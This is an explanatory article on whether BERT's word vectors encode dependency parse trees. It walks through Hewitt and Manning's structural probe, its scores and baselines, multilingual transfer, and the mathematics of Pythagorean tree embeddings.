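# Does BERT represent sentences as parse trees in its vector space, and does it use them?

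## BERT, dependency trees and probes

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It converts each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It learned to do this from plain text, without grammatical annotations. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) reported that applying a single linear map to BERT's word vectors makes the distances between them approximate the distances between words in a parse tree, a diagram that shows which word of a sentence depends on which.

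Researchers have argued ever since about whether that result shows that BERT's vector space contains parse trees and, if it does, whether BERT's predictions depend on them. Most of the experiments on BERT itself date from 2019 to 2022, but *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies Hewitt and Manning's procedure to newer and larger language models.

### How BERT works

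*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) that depends only on the token's identity, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second stretch of text in the input. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention computes a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors for each token, and the layer uses the mixture to update that token's vector. Each token can therefore draw on words to its left and right, whereas in the GPT model of the same year it could draw only on those to its left.

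Each layer of BERT outputs a contextual vector for each token. The word "barks" gets one vector in "the dog barks" and another in "the barks of old oaks", whereas older methods gave both the same vector. When BERT splits a word into several tokens, Hewitt and Manning average the tokens' vectors so that every word has one vector per layer.

BERT comes in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers (768 dimensions) and 110 million adjustable parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, 1024 dimensions and 340 million parameters.

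Devlin and colleagues trained both sizes of BERT mainly to fill in gaps. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and had BERT predict each original token from the last-layer vector at its position. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker. Because the marker never appears when people later apply the model to a task, they replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the remaining 10% unchanged. BERT also learned to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in its source. The training text was about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, without parse trees.

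*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a Stanford NLP Group blog post about Hewitt and Manning's work, illustrates why gap-filling might lead a model to learn grammar with the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food" in a row, but the chef is the one without food. A model that connects "was" with "chef" will make better guesses about what comes next in the story. Training therefore plausibly encourages some sensitivity to syntax, but the example doesn't show what form that sensitivity takes.

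After this first round of training, called pretraining, users fine-tune BERT for a particular task. They add a small output layer and continue training all the parameters on labelled examples. For question answering, the new layer scores each word of a passage as the possible start or end of the answer. For natural language inference, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the new layer classifies the pair using the vector of a special token at the front of the input. Fine-tuning can change the contextual vectors, so a finding about pretrained BERT may not hold after fine-tuning.

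Researchers have also studied two variants of BERT. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture but was trained for longer, on more text, and without the task of predicting whether one passage follows another. Multilingual BERT was trained on Wikipedia text in about a hundred languages.

### Dependency trees

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence, except the root, to the one word it depends on. The root is usually the main verb.

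In the sentence "The dog near the cats barks", the root is "barks", and "dog" depends on it as its subject. The first "The" and "cats" both depend on "dog", "cats" because "near the cats" describes the dog. "Near" and the second "the" depend on "cats". The tree therefore has five links for six words, and a tree over *n* words always has *n* − 1 links.

Tree distance is the number of links on the path between two words. From "cats" to "barks" the path runs through "dog", so the distance is 2, although the two words stand side by side. From "dog" to "barks" it is 1, although three words come between them. The full set of distances looks like this:

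| | The | dog | near | the | cats | barks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **near** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **the** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **cats** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **barks** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The table of distances is enough to redraw the tree, because the word pairs at distance 1 are exactly the links. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that each undirected tree corresponds to one set of distances and vice versa. A method that predicts only distances can therefore count as a test for trees.

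The distances show that "dog" and "barks" are linked, but not which depends on which. Tree depth, the number of links between a word and the root, determines the direction, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. Here "barks" has depth 0, "dog" 1, "The" and "cats" 2, and "near" and "the" 3.

To train and score anything on trees, researchers need a treebank, a collection of sentences that people have already parsed. The best known for English is the Penn Treebank, whose trees group words into nested phrases. Its makers, Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, count about 3 million words of parsed text from 1989 to 1996, some of it from the *Wall Street Journal*. Software can convert the trees into dependency trees, as the Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford Dependencies* page explains, and Hewitt and Manning used *Journal* sentences in that form.

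For other languages, the usual source of treebanks is Universal Dependencies, an open project whose 600-plus contributors annotate different languages under one set of guidelines. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used its May 2019 version, which had 146 treebanks in 83 languages. By November 2025, the project had 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to its *Download UD treebanks* page.

The two schemes sometimes give the same sentence different trees. The table above follows Universal Dependencies, where a preposition depends on its noun. According to Universal Dependencies' *case* guideline, Stanford Dependencies put the preposition between the noun and the word the phrase modifies. On that analysis, "cats" depends on "near" and "near" depends on "dog", so "cats" is three links from "barks" rather than two. Hewitt and Manning count this sort of disagreement as a reason to predict distances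 rather than which word governs which, because a model's vectors can differ from the annotations on prepositions and still match most of the tree's overall structure.

### Why tree distance matters for agreement

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". Linguists use agreement to test sensitivity to structure, because other nouns can come between the subject and the verb. In "The dog near the cats barks", the plural "cats" comes right before the verb, so a system that copied the number of the nearest noun would wrongly produce "bark".

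Tree distance identifies the noun that the verb agrees with. In "The dog near the cats barks", "dog" is one link from the verb and "cats" is two, so a rule that takes the closest noun in the tree gives "barks". The rule still works with more nouns in between. In "The dog near the cats behind the sheds barks", "dog" is more words away from the verb but still one link away in the tree. Hewitt and Manning give this as a reason to study the whole set of distances, since it would explain how a model gets agreement right despite intervening nouns, which the literature calls attractors.

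BERT does well on such tests. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies, concludes that BERT takes agreement into account when it fills in a masked word, even across an intervening clause and in meaningless sentences.

However, more than one mechanism could produce this correct behaviour. A rule that made the verb agree with the *first* noun in the sentence would also produce "barks" here, without using a tree. Test sets can include sentences where that rule fails, such as "Near the cats the dog barks", but there is always another shortcut to rule out. This is one reason to examine the vectors directly.

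### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from another model's vectors. To probe for tree distance, they run the sentences of a treebank through BERT and record the contextual vectors at one layer. They train the probe to predict the annotated distance between each pair of words from their two vectors, then test it on sentences it was not trained on. BERT's parameters stay fixed throughout, so any tree structure in the probe's predictions was either already in the vectors or came from the probe's own training.

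Researchers keep probes small because, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data could learn any task, and its success would then reveal nothing about BERT. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is linear, with one version for distance and another for depth.

The first of two scores that recur in this literature is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of the true tree's links that the predicted tree contains. A link counts as correct regardless of its direction or grammatical label, and Hewitt and Manning leave out punctuation. Researchers get the predicted tree from predicted distances by computing the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

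Suppose a probe attaches the verb in the example sentence to the wrong noun. Its tree has the links The–dog, dog–cats, cats–near, cats–the and cats–barks. The first four are in the true tree, but the fifth should be dog–barks, so UUAS is 4/5, or 80%. A tree can therefore score fairly well even when it gets wrong the link that determines whether the verb should be "barks" or "bark".

The other score, distance Spearman, uses all the distances, not just the links. For each word, it measures how closely the ranking of the other words by predicted distance matches their ranking by true distance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Hewitt and Manning average the result over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

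The same wrong tree has a distance Spearman of about 0.63, averaged over its six words. The true distances from "barks" to the other five words, in sentence order, are 2, 1, 3, 3 and 2. In the wrong tree they are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0. For the other words it lies between 0.61 and 0.82. One misplaced link lowers the UUAS by only a fifth, but it changes the distance from "barks" to every other word, and all of those changes affect distance Spearman. So a claim that one probe recovers "more syntax" than another may depend on the choice of score.

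### Encoding and use

Here, a property is *encoded* if a probe can predict it from the model's vectors. A model *uses* an encoded property if changing that property in the vectors changes the model's output accordingly. Probe scores are evidence that a property is encoded, but not that the model uses it, as a toy case shows.

Suppose each contextual vector **h** consists of two blocks, **a** and **b**. The rest of the network computes its output from **a** alone, while the tree distances can be computed from **b**. A probe trained on the whole vector would recover the distances perfectly from **b**. Replacing **b** with values that encode a different tree would nevertheless leave the network's output unchanged. Real vectors do not divide this neatly, but a linear probe is trained only to find the directions that best predict the tree, and these may not be the directions BERT's later layers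 depend on.

Under the definition of use, the output must also change in the way the new tree requires, since almost any large alteration to a vector will disturb a prediction. In the example, a researcher could hide the verb and alter the vectors until a probe places "cats", rather than "dog", one link from the gap. (A vector altered this way is called a counterfactual vector.) If BERT chooses the verb's number by tree distance, "bark" should become more probable and "barks" less probable.

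*Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a paper on syntax in neural language models, distinguishes between what the probe has learned, what is present in the vectors, and what the model uses in its original task. A high score could in principle reflect only what the probe has learned. Low scores are ambiguous too, since a property may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

Researchers tend towards one of three views. Hewitt and Manning hold that the tree is in the vector space. They argue that its distances and depths are approximately encoded as a global property of BERT's geometry, which they find remarkable because BERT was never trained on parses. Hall Maudslay and colleagues think the result shows less than it seems to, because the conclusion depends markedly on the probe's design and the choice of score, and a finding about the measuring tool can be mistaken for a finding about BERT.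 The third view is that only intervention can show whether BERT uses the tree. Rogers and colleagues lean towards this view when they recommend studying what BERT relies on as it makes a prediction, for example by removing a kind of information from the vectors and checking whether performance drops. This view is compatible with accepting all of Hewitt and Manning's measurements, since their experiments change nothing inside BERT.

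## The finding that a linear map turns vector distance into tree distance

Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear map that picks out the part of BERT's vector space holding the parse tree. They did not expect the plain distance between two vectors to match tree distance, because a contextual vector has to hold many kinds of information about a word, and the word's place in the tree is at most one of them.

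### The distance probe

A linear map is a matrix, here called B, that turns a vector **h** into a new vector B**h**. Each number in the new vector is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one, and the entries of B are the weights. To predict the tree distance between the *i*th and *j*th words of a sentence, the probe subtracts one contextual vector from the other, applies B to the difference, and takes the squared length of the result, which is the sum of the squares of its numbers:

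predicted distance = ‖B(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)‖²

Hewitt and Manning squared the length because squared lengths consistently matched tree distances better than plain lengths did. The probe learns only the entries of B. For BERT-base, a square B has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000.

The same formula also defines a new distance measure in BERT's own space. With A = BᵀB, the predicted distance is (**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)ᵀA(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ), which can weight differences in some directions heavily and ignore differences in others. This is why Hewitt and Manning describe their result as a property of BERT's vector space.

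Training adjusts B until the predictions fit the treebank as well as they can. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

loss = Σₛ (1/*n*ₛ²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | *d*ₛ(*i*, *j*) − ‖B(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)‖² |

Here *s* runs over the training sentences, *n*ₛ is the number of words in sentence *s*, and *d*ₛ(*i*, *j*) is the true tree distance between its words *i* and *j*. The inner sum adds the absolute errors for all pairs of words. It has *n*ₛ² terms because it counts each pair in both orders and each word with itself. A 40-word sentence has 1,600 terms and a 10-word sentence has 100, so long sentences would dominate the training without the division by *n*ₛ².

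### From distances to a tree

A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. Take "dog", "barks" and "cats" from "The dog near the cats barks", and treat them as a sentence of three words. Suppose that their contextual vectors have only three numbers each: (0, 0, 5) for "dog", (0.95, 0, −2) for "barks" and (−0.1, 1.09, 3) for "cats". Suppose also that training has produced a B that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third, which might reflect something unrelated to syntax. (A real B mixes all the numbers.)

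| Pair | True tree distance | Squared distance before the map | Squared distance after the map | Error after the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–barks | 1 | 49.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| dog–cats | 1 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| cats–barks | 2 | 27.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The errors add up to 0.6. The loss counts each pair twice, which makes 1.2, and divides by 3², so these three words contribute about 0.13.

The minimum spanning tree then turns the distances into a parse. *Derivational Probing* (2025), a later study of how trees take shape across a model's layers, builds it with Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link that connects a new word to the tree. Starting from "dog", it first adds "barks", at 0.9. It then attaches "cats" to "dog", at 1.2, rather than to "barks", at 2.3. Both links are correct, so UUAS is 100% even though none of the three predicted distances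 is exact.

Without the map, the algorithm would link "dog" to "cats" at 5.2 and then attach "barks" to "cats" at 27.3, wrongly making the nearest noun the verb's subject. The map also helps with real vectors. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT-large and two newer models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The probes recovered links far more accurately than distances between the raw vectors did.

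### The depth probe

Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to recover the direction of each link. It maps each word's vector so that the squared length of the result, ‖B**h**ᵢ‖², approximates the word's depth in the tree. The loss again adds up absolute errors, but it divides by *n* instead of *n*² because a sentence of *n* words has *n* depths. If the depth probe gave 0.2 for "barks", 0.9 for "dog" and 1.8 for "cats", then "barks" would be the root, "dog" would depend on "barks", and "cats" would depend on "dog".

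Hewitt and Manning scored the two probes separately. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues combined them in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020). Their procedure makes the shallowest word the root, allows links only from shallower words to deeper ones, and picks the directed tree with the smallest total distance. On multilingual BERT, the combined probes found the correct head for more than 79% of words in some languages. This test is harder than UUAS because each link must also point in the right direction.

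### The experiment and its scores

Hewitt and Manning used the standard training, development and test split of the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues reran the experiment on the same data in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) and counted about 800,000 links between words in the training set.

Besides BERT-base and BERT-large, Hewitt and Manning probed ELMo, an earlier language model whose two upper layers are recurrent networks that read the sentence word by word in both directions. They developed their hypotheses while studying models like ELMo and applied them to BERT unchanged, so the form of the probe was not fitted to BERT.

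The table gives the scores on the test sentences. The number after each model's name is the layer. The last two columns come from the depth probe. Root accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root, and depth Spearman is the rank correlation between predicted and true depths.

| Vectors | UUAS | Distance Spearman | Root accuracy | Depth Spearman |
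|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Average of nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

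A UUAS of 82.5 means that about 16 of the 19 links in a typical 20-word sentence are correct. The trees are approximate, but BERT-base scores 20 points above the best baseline, and BERT-large almost 23.

### What the baselines rule out

The chain links each word to the next. It gets 48.9% of the links right because about half of the links in these English trees join neighbouring words. Vectors that encoded only word position could reach this score, so only the margin above it is evidence that the vectors encode anything more.

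ELMo's layer 0 gives each word a vector built from its spelling, with no information about the rest of the sentence or the word's position in it. If the probe could score well by learning from the treebank which words tend to go together, such as articles with nouns, it would score well on these vectors, but it recovers only 26.8% of the links. The depth probe, however, finds the root in 54.3% of sentences from these vectors, presumably because the root is usually a verb and many verbs are recognisable on their own. The right baseline for BERT-large's 90.1% for finding the root is therefore at least 54.3%, not the chain's 2.9%.

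The third baseline tests whether it helps to know a word's neighbours. Hewitt and Manning gave each word a weighted average of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve with each word of distance. This brought UUAS to 51.7, hardly better than the chain.

The strongest baseline passes the layer-0 vectors through a recurrent layer of the same size as ELMo's, but with random weights. Its output mixes information from the whole sentence, so a probe that could learn to parse from any sufficiently rich input should succeed on it. UUAS rises to 59.8, but Hewitt and Manning found that the resulting trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. ELMo's layer 1 has the same capacity but is trained on text, and it scores 17 points higher. That difference is a fairly direct measure of what the training adds.

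This control is less exact for BERT, because BERT uses self-attention instead of recurrent layers. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) used a closer control. They replaced the weights of multilingual BERT's attention layers with random numbers and kept its initial token and position vectors. The probe scored 57.4 on English with the randomised model and 80.1 with the trained one.

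In 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues added a further control, using a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had pretrained on sentences with their words in random order. The probe's best UUAS on this model was 9.3, compared with 81.5 on BERT-base under the same procedure. A random tree over *n* words contains any given link with probability 2/*n*, or 10% for a 20-word sentence, so the probe did about as well as guessing. Evidently, the probe can recover parse trees only if the model was trained on text in its normal order, and training on words that occur together is not enough.

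These controls all vary the vectors and keep the probe the same, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the probe's training alone. However, Hall Maudslay and colleagues later kept the vectors the same and compared the probe with a parser.

### The layers and dimensions that hold the tree

The tree is easiest to recover from the middle layers. In BERT-base the best layer is the 7th of 12, and in BERT-large it is the 15th or 16th of 24, depending on which score is used. Vigneaux and colleagues also trained probes on the vectors halfway through each layer of BERT-base, and found the peak partway through the 8th layer, just after self-attention has mixed in information from the other words. They also found that probes on deeper layers were more likely to recover links between words that are far apart in the sentence.

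Their rerun included four other models trained on ordinary text, and all of them had recoverable trees. UUAS on the development sentences was 78.8 for DeBERTa-v3-base, 78.3 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 77.6 for GPT-2, and 76.2 for ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT. The finding is therefore not limited to BERT, though all four scored below BERT-base's 81.5.

Hewitt and Manning also asked how much of the space the tree takes up. They trained probes in which B had only *k* rows, so that B**h** had *k* numbers, and varied *k*. This limited B's rank, the number of independent directions it can preserve, to at most *k*. Accuracy stopped improving once *k* reached 64 or 128, which is between 6% and 17% of the dimensions of BERT's vectors, depending on the model and the value of *k*. ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large all needed about the same rank, which Hewitt and Manning noted "with curiosity"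 but did not explain.

The low rank strengthens the positive result because it limits what the probe can learn by itself. With *k* at 64, a probe for BERT-base has about 49,000 parameters, compared with 590,000 for the full matrix, and recovers the trees equally well. The low rank also leaves most of BERT's space free for information unrelated to tree distance.

### Why the hypothesis is strict

Hewitt and Manning call the notion of syntactic knowledge they tested "extremely strict". One reason is that the same B has to work for every sentence, whatever its length or construction. When the probe predicts the distance between "dog" and "barks", it uses only those two vectors, so any relevant information about the words in between must already be in them.

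B also has to fit the distance between every pair of words in a sentence, whether or not they are linked. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, of which only 19 are links. A method that predicts each word's head has to get 19 choices right, whereas B has to place 20 points so that all 190 distances match the tree. Moving the point for "dog" to correct its distance from "barks" would also change its distance from most of the other words.

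Chi and colleagues point out that a probe could get a perfect UUAS by making every linked pair close and every other pair far apart, without getting the longer distances right. The distance Spearman of 0.87 for BERT-large is therefore more relevant to the claim about geometry, though the random recurrent layer already reaches 0.73.

Hewitt and Manning limited their conclusion to the hypothesis they had tested. They did not claim that their probe was the best way to get parses out of BERT, and they thought a deep neural probe would almost certainly parse more accurately.

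They also did not claim to show that BERT relies on the tree. On subject-verb agreement, the Stanford NLP Group blog post only shows the trees that a probe on BERT-large's layer 16 predicts for four sentences, each with more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stay close in all four trees, even though the trees contain errors that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. The subject and verb also stay close when the verb is wrongly plural, so the probe does not seem to just match words of the same number. The post leaves a full study to later work and notes that this differs from the usual agreement test because BERT is given the verb and does not have to choose its form.

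Larger tests have been less favourable. Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 controlled sentences and scored the probes on the link between subject and verb. When adverbs separated the two, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also report that probes fail on simple sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", where a noun other than the subject comes right before the verb.

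### One map for many languages

The *Journal* results come from one language and one kind of text. Using trees from Universal Dependencies, Chi and colleagues extended them to multilingual BERT and 11 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Latvian and Spanish. A probe trained and tested on the same language beat the stronger of two baselines by an average of 22 points of UUAS. Layers 7 and 8 again gave the best results, and raising the probe's rank above about 64 to 128 brought no gain.

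Chi and colleagues then checked whether the tree occupies the same part of the space in each language, by training probes on some languages and testing them on others. If multilingual BERT used a separate region for each language, a map trained on French would be useless for Finnish. The table averages the scores over the 11 test languages.

| Probe trained on | UUAS | Distance Spearman |
|---|---|---|
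| The test language | 76.8 | 0.82 |
| All 11 languages together | 74.1 | 0.80 |
| The other 10 languages | 70.4 | 0.79 |
| The best single other language | 68.5 | 0.78 |
| *Baseline:* randomised multilingual BERT | 52.9 | 0.65 |
| *Baseline:* left-to-right chain | 47.9 | 0.55 |

A map trained without any trees from the test language keeps about 70% of the improvement over the baselines. A single map for all 11 languages keeps 88%.

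Probes transfer unevenly between languages, however. A probe trained on French scores 75.8 on Spanish, only 4 points below one trained on Spanish itself. On Chinese, the best probe trained on another language scores 51.1, compared with about 66 for one trained on Chinese. A probe trained on Arabic scores 47.2 on English, below the randomised model's 57.4. Chi and colleagues also measured the angles between the subspaces picked out by each language's map. Probes tended to transfer better between languages with smaller angles, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The languages in multilingual BERT therefore share a good part of the tree geometry, but not all of it.

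Transfer might still depend on similar word order. French adjectives can be used to test this because some precede the noun and others follow it. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective first recovered 86% of the links to French adjectives after the noun, compared with 84% for those before it. Shared vocabulary is harder to rule out because related languages have many word pieces in common. Chi and colleagues could not separate its effect for every pair of languages, but they found some transfer between languages with very little overlap.

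The choice of annotation scheme also affects the scores. Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes for 13 languages on two versions of each treebank: Universal Dependencies, which links content words directly, and an alternative that places function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries higher in the tree. Multilingual BERT fitted Universal Dependencies better by 3 points at layer 7, with Basque, Turkish and to some extent Finnish as exceptions. Parsers trained on the two versions did almost equally well, so the difference is probably not because one scheme is easier to learn. As Hewitt and Manning argued, predicting distances makes the probe less sensitive to disagreements about prepositions, but those disagreements still affect it.

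### Directions that match grammatical relations

The evidence so far concerns the length of the mapped differences, but Chi and colleagues also looked at their direction. For every link they computed B(**h**_head − **h**_dependent), the arrow from the dependent to its head after the map. Training pushes the squared length of each arrow towards 1, because linked words are at tree distance 1. It uses no labels for the kind of link, such as verb to subject or noun to adjective, so if arrows for the same relation point the same way, the probe cannot have learned that from labels.

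Chi and colleagues mapped the vectors to 32 dimensions and plotted 100,000 arrows with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep neighbours together when drawing high-dimensional points on a plane. The arrows formed clusters that largely matched the relations in Universal Dependencies, and the same relation in different languages usually fell in the same cluster. Subjects were separate from objects, and indirect objects were grouped with direct objects. In the randomised model, the clusters mostly corresponded to individual words, with separate clusters for English "for" and French "pour".

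Some clusters departed from Universal Dependencies in ways that suggest word order influenced them. Adjectives before the noun clustered separately from adjectives after it. Phrases that add circumstances such as time or place clustered with subjects when they came near the start of the sentence, and with objects otherwise.

This evidence is weaker than the scores because it comes from looking at plots. When Chi and colleagues drew the same arrows with principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that keeps the directions of greatest variation, they saw no clear pattern. With PCA in place of the probe's map, a t-SNE plot still showed the main groups, but subjects overlapped with objects, and adjectives after the noun split up by language. So the vectors seem to contain the relations already, and the probe's map makes them easier to separate. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference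 in Multilingual BERT* (2022) later supported the finding with measurements. Grammatical relations could be recovered across languages, most accurately at layers 7 and 8, and more accurately than from context-free vectors or an untrained model.

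## Why tree distance appears as squared distance

Hewitt and Manning squared their distances because that fitted the treebank better, but they did not explain why it did. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. For most trees, no set of points in ordinary space has distances equal to the tree distances, but every tree has a set of points whose squared distances equal them exactly.

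### Why plain distance fails

The sentence "The dog near the cats barks" shows the problem. "Dog" links to "The", "cats" and "barks". Each of these three words is at tree distance 1 from "dog" and distance 2 from each of the others.

Suppose six points in space had exactly the tree's distances. The path from "The" to "cats" through "dog" would have length 1 + 1 = 2, the same as the direct distance, so "dog" would have to be the midpoint between them. By the same reasoning, "dog" would also be the midpoint between "The" and "barks". "Cats" and "barks" would then both have to be at the single point directly opposite "The" at distance 1 from "dog", although they should be 2 apart.

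Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the argument holds in any number of them. If all three neighbours stay at distance 1 from "dog", the best compromise spaces them evenly around it, 1.73 apart instead of 2. The same problem arises wherever a word has three or more links. Coenen and colleagues conclude that only chains, in which no word has more than two links, can keep their distances exactly.

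### A perpendicular step for every link

By Pythagoras's theorem, two perpendicular steps of length 1 end at a squared distance of 2 from the start. A third step of length 1, perpendicular to both, makes the squared distance 3. So if every link in a tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between the ends of a path of *m* links is *m*.

For the example sentence, put the root at zero. Then give every other word the coordinates of the word it depends on, plus 1 in a coordinate of its own:

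| Word | Depends on | Position |
|---|---|---|
| barks | (root) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| dog | barks | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| The | dog | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cats | dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| near | cats | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
| the | cats | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) |

The positions of "The" and "near" differ by 1 in each of the second, third and fourth coordinates, so their squared distance is 3. Their tree distance is also 3, because the path between them goes through "dog" and "cats". The two distances are also equal for the other 14 pairs.

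Coenen and colleagues call a layout a power-*p* embedding if the plain distance between any two points, raised to the power *p*, equals their tree distance. They call a power-2 embedding a *Pythagorean embedding* and prove that any tree with *n* nodes has one in *n* − 1 dimensions.

The proof generalises the table. Call the root *t*₀ and the other nodes *t*₁ to *t*ₙ₋₁, and take *n* − 1 perpendicular vectors of length 1, **e**₁ to **e**ₙ₋₁. Define the position *f* of each node by

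*f*(*t*₀) = 0 and *f*(*t*ᵢ) = *f*(parent of *t*ᵢ) + **e**ᵢ

The path between two nodes *x* and *y* goes up from *x* to their nearest common ancestor and then down to *y*. Every step above that ancestor is part of both positions, so it cancels in *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*). This leaves one vector for each link on the path, with a plus or minus sign. If the path has *m* links, these are *m* perpendicular vectors of length 1, so ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖² = *m*.

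Any two Pythagorean embeddings of the same tree differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. A probe that fitted a sentence perfectly would therefore place every link at right angles to every other link in the sentence. If the root is at zero, the squared length of each word's position vector equals the word's depth (the vector for "near" has three 1s, and its depth is 3), so in the ideal case a single map could serve as both the distance probe and the depth probe.

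Under the theorem, a 50-word sentence needs 49 dimensions, because its parse tree has 49 links and each must be perpendicular to all the others. Hewitt and Manning's probes stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, which is enough for such a sentence. But the theorem applies to one tree at a time, so we can't use it to work out how many dimensions a single map needs to work for every sentence.

### Random steps and other powers

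In the exact construction, each link needs a direction that no other link uses, so placing a word requires keeping track of the whole tree. Coenen and colleagues also describe a *random-branch embedding*, which avoids this. It places each word at the position of the word it depends on, plus a random vector with an average squared length of 1. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the squared distances are close to the tree distances.

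Placing a word then requires only the position of its head (the word it depends on) and a new random step. This makes it easier to imagine a network like BERT producing the format, because self-attention can bring information from one word's vector into another's. Coenen and colleagues did not show that BERT builds its vectors this way.

The average squared distance between two words *m* links apart is exactly *m*. The spread around that average shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If each step has *d* independent normally distributed coordinates with variance 1/*d*, the squared distance has a standard deviation of *m*√(2/*d*). For words four links apart, that standard deviation is about 0.7 in 64 dimensions and 0.18 in 1,024.

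Coenen and colleagues also prove that for any power below 2, some tree has no exact embedding. For powers below 1, even a chain of three words has none, because its ends would have to be more than 2 apart while each was 1 from the middle word. The midpoint argument covers a power of exactly 1.

When *p* is between 1 and 2, no arrangement of vectors fits a word with too many neighbours. All *k* neighbours must be at distance 1 from the word and 2^(1/*p*) from each other, which is more than √2. But among any *k* points at distance 1 from a centre, at least one pair is no more than √(2 + 2/(*k* − 1)) apart, and this limit falls towards √2 as *k* grows. With *p* = 1.5, for example, the neighbours have to be 1.587 apart. This is possible for four neighbours but not for five, where the limit is 1.581. A verb with a subject, an object, an auxiliary, an adverb and a prepositional phrase has five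 neighbours.

Two is therefore the smallest power that works for every tree. Higher powers also work, by an older theorem of the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the layouts those powers produce. The reason to prefer squaring to cubing is that its layouts have a known simple description.

### How BERT departs from the ideal

To compare BERT with the ideal, Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to vectors from layer 16 of BERT-large and plotted the results in two dimensions. For the sentence "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", they drew BERT's layout next to an exact Pythagorean embedding, a random-branch embedding and a completely random layout. BERT's layout looked like the first two. They compared the layouts by eye, and the plots also showed consistent departures from the ideal, such as prepositions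 that sat too close to the words they relate to.

Using a single map for both distance and depth lowers accuracy in practice, although it would work in the ideal case. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained one map for both on BERT-base's layer 7, and UUAS fell from 79.8 to 73.8 and root accuracy from 88.0 to 83.3.

The links also differ in length from those in a Pythagorean embedding, where every link has squared length 1. Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 across grammatical relations. The shortest links included those between a verb and its particle ("give up") and between a verb and an adverbial clause. The longest included those inside fixed expressions ("as well as") and between a passive verb and its auxiliary ("was eaten").

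Random error can't easily explain these differences, because although individual links vary in length in a random-branch embedding, each relation would still average 1 over many examples. Coenen and colleagues take them as a sign that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative aspect that dependency grammar lacks.

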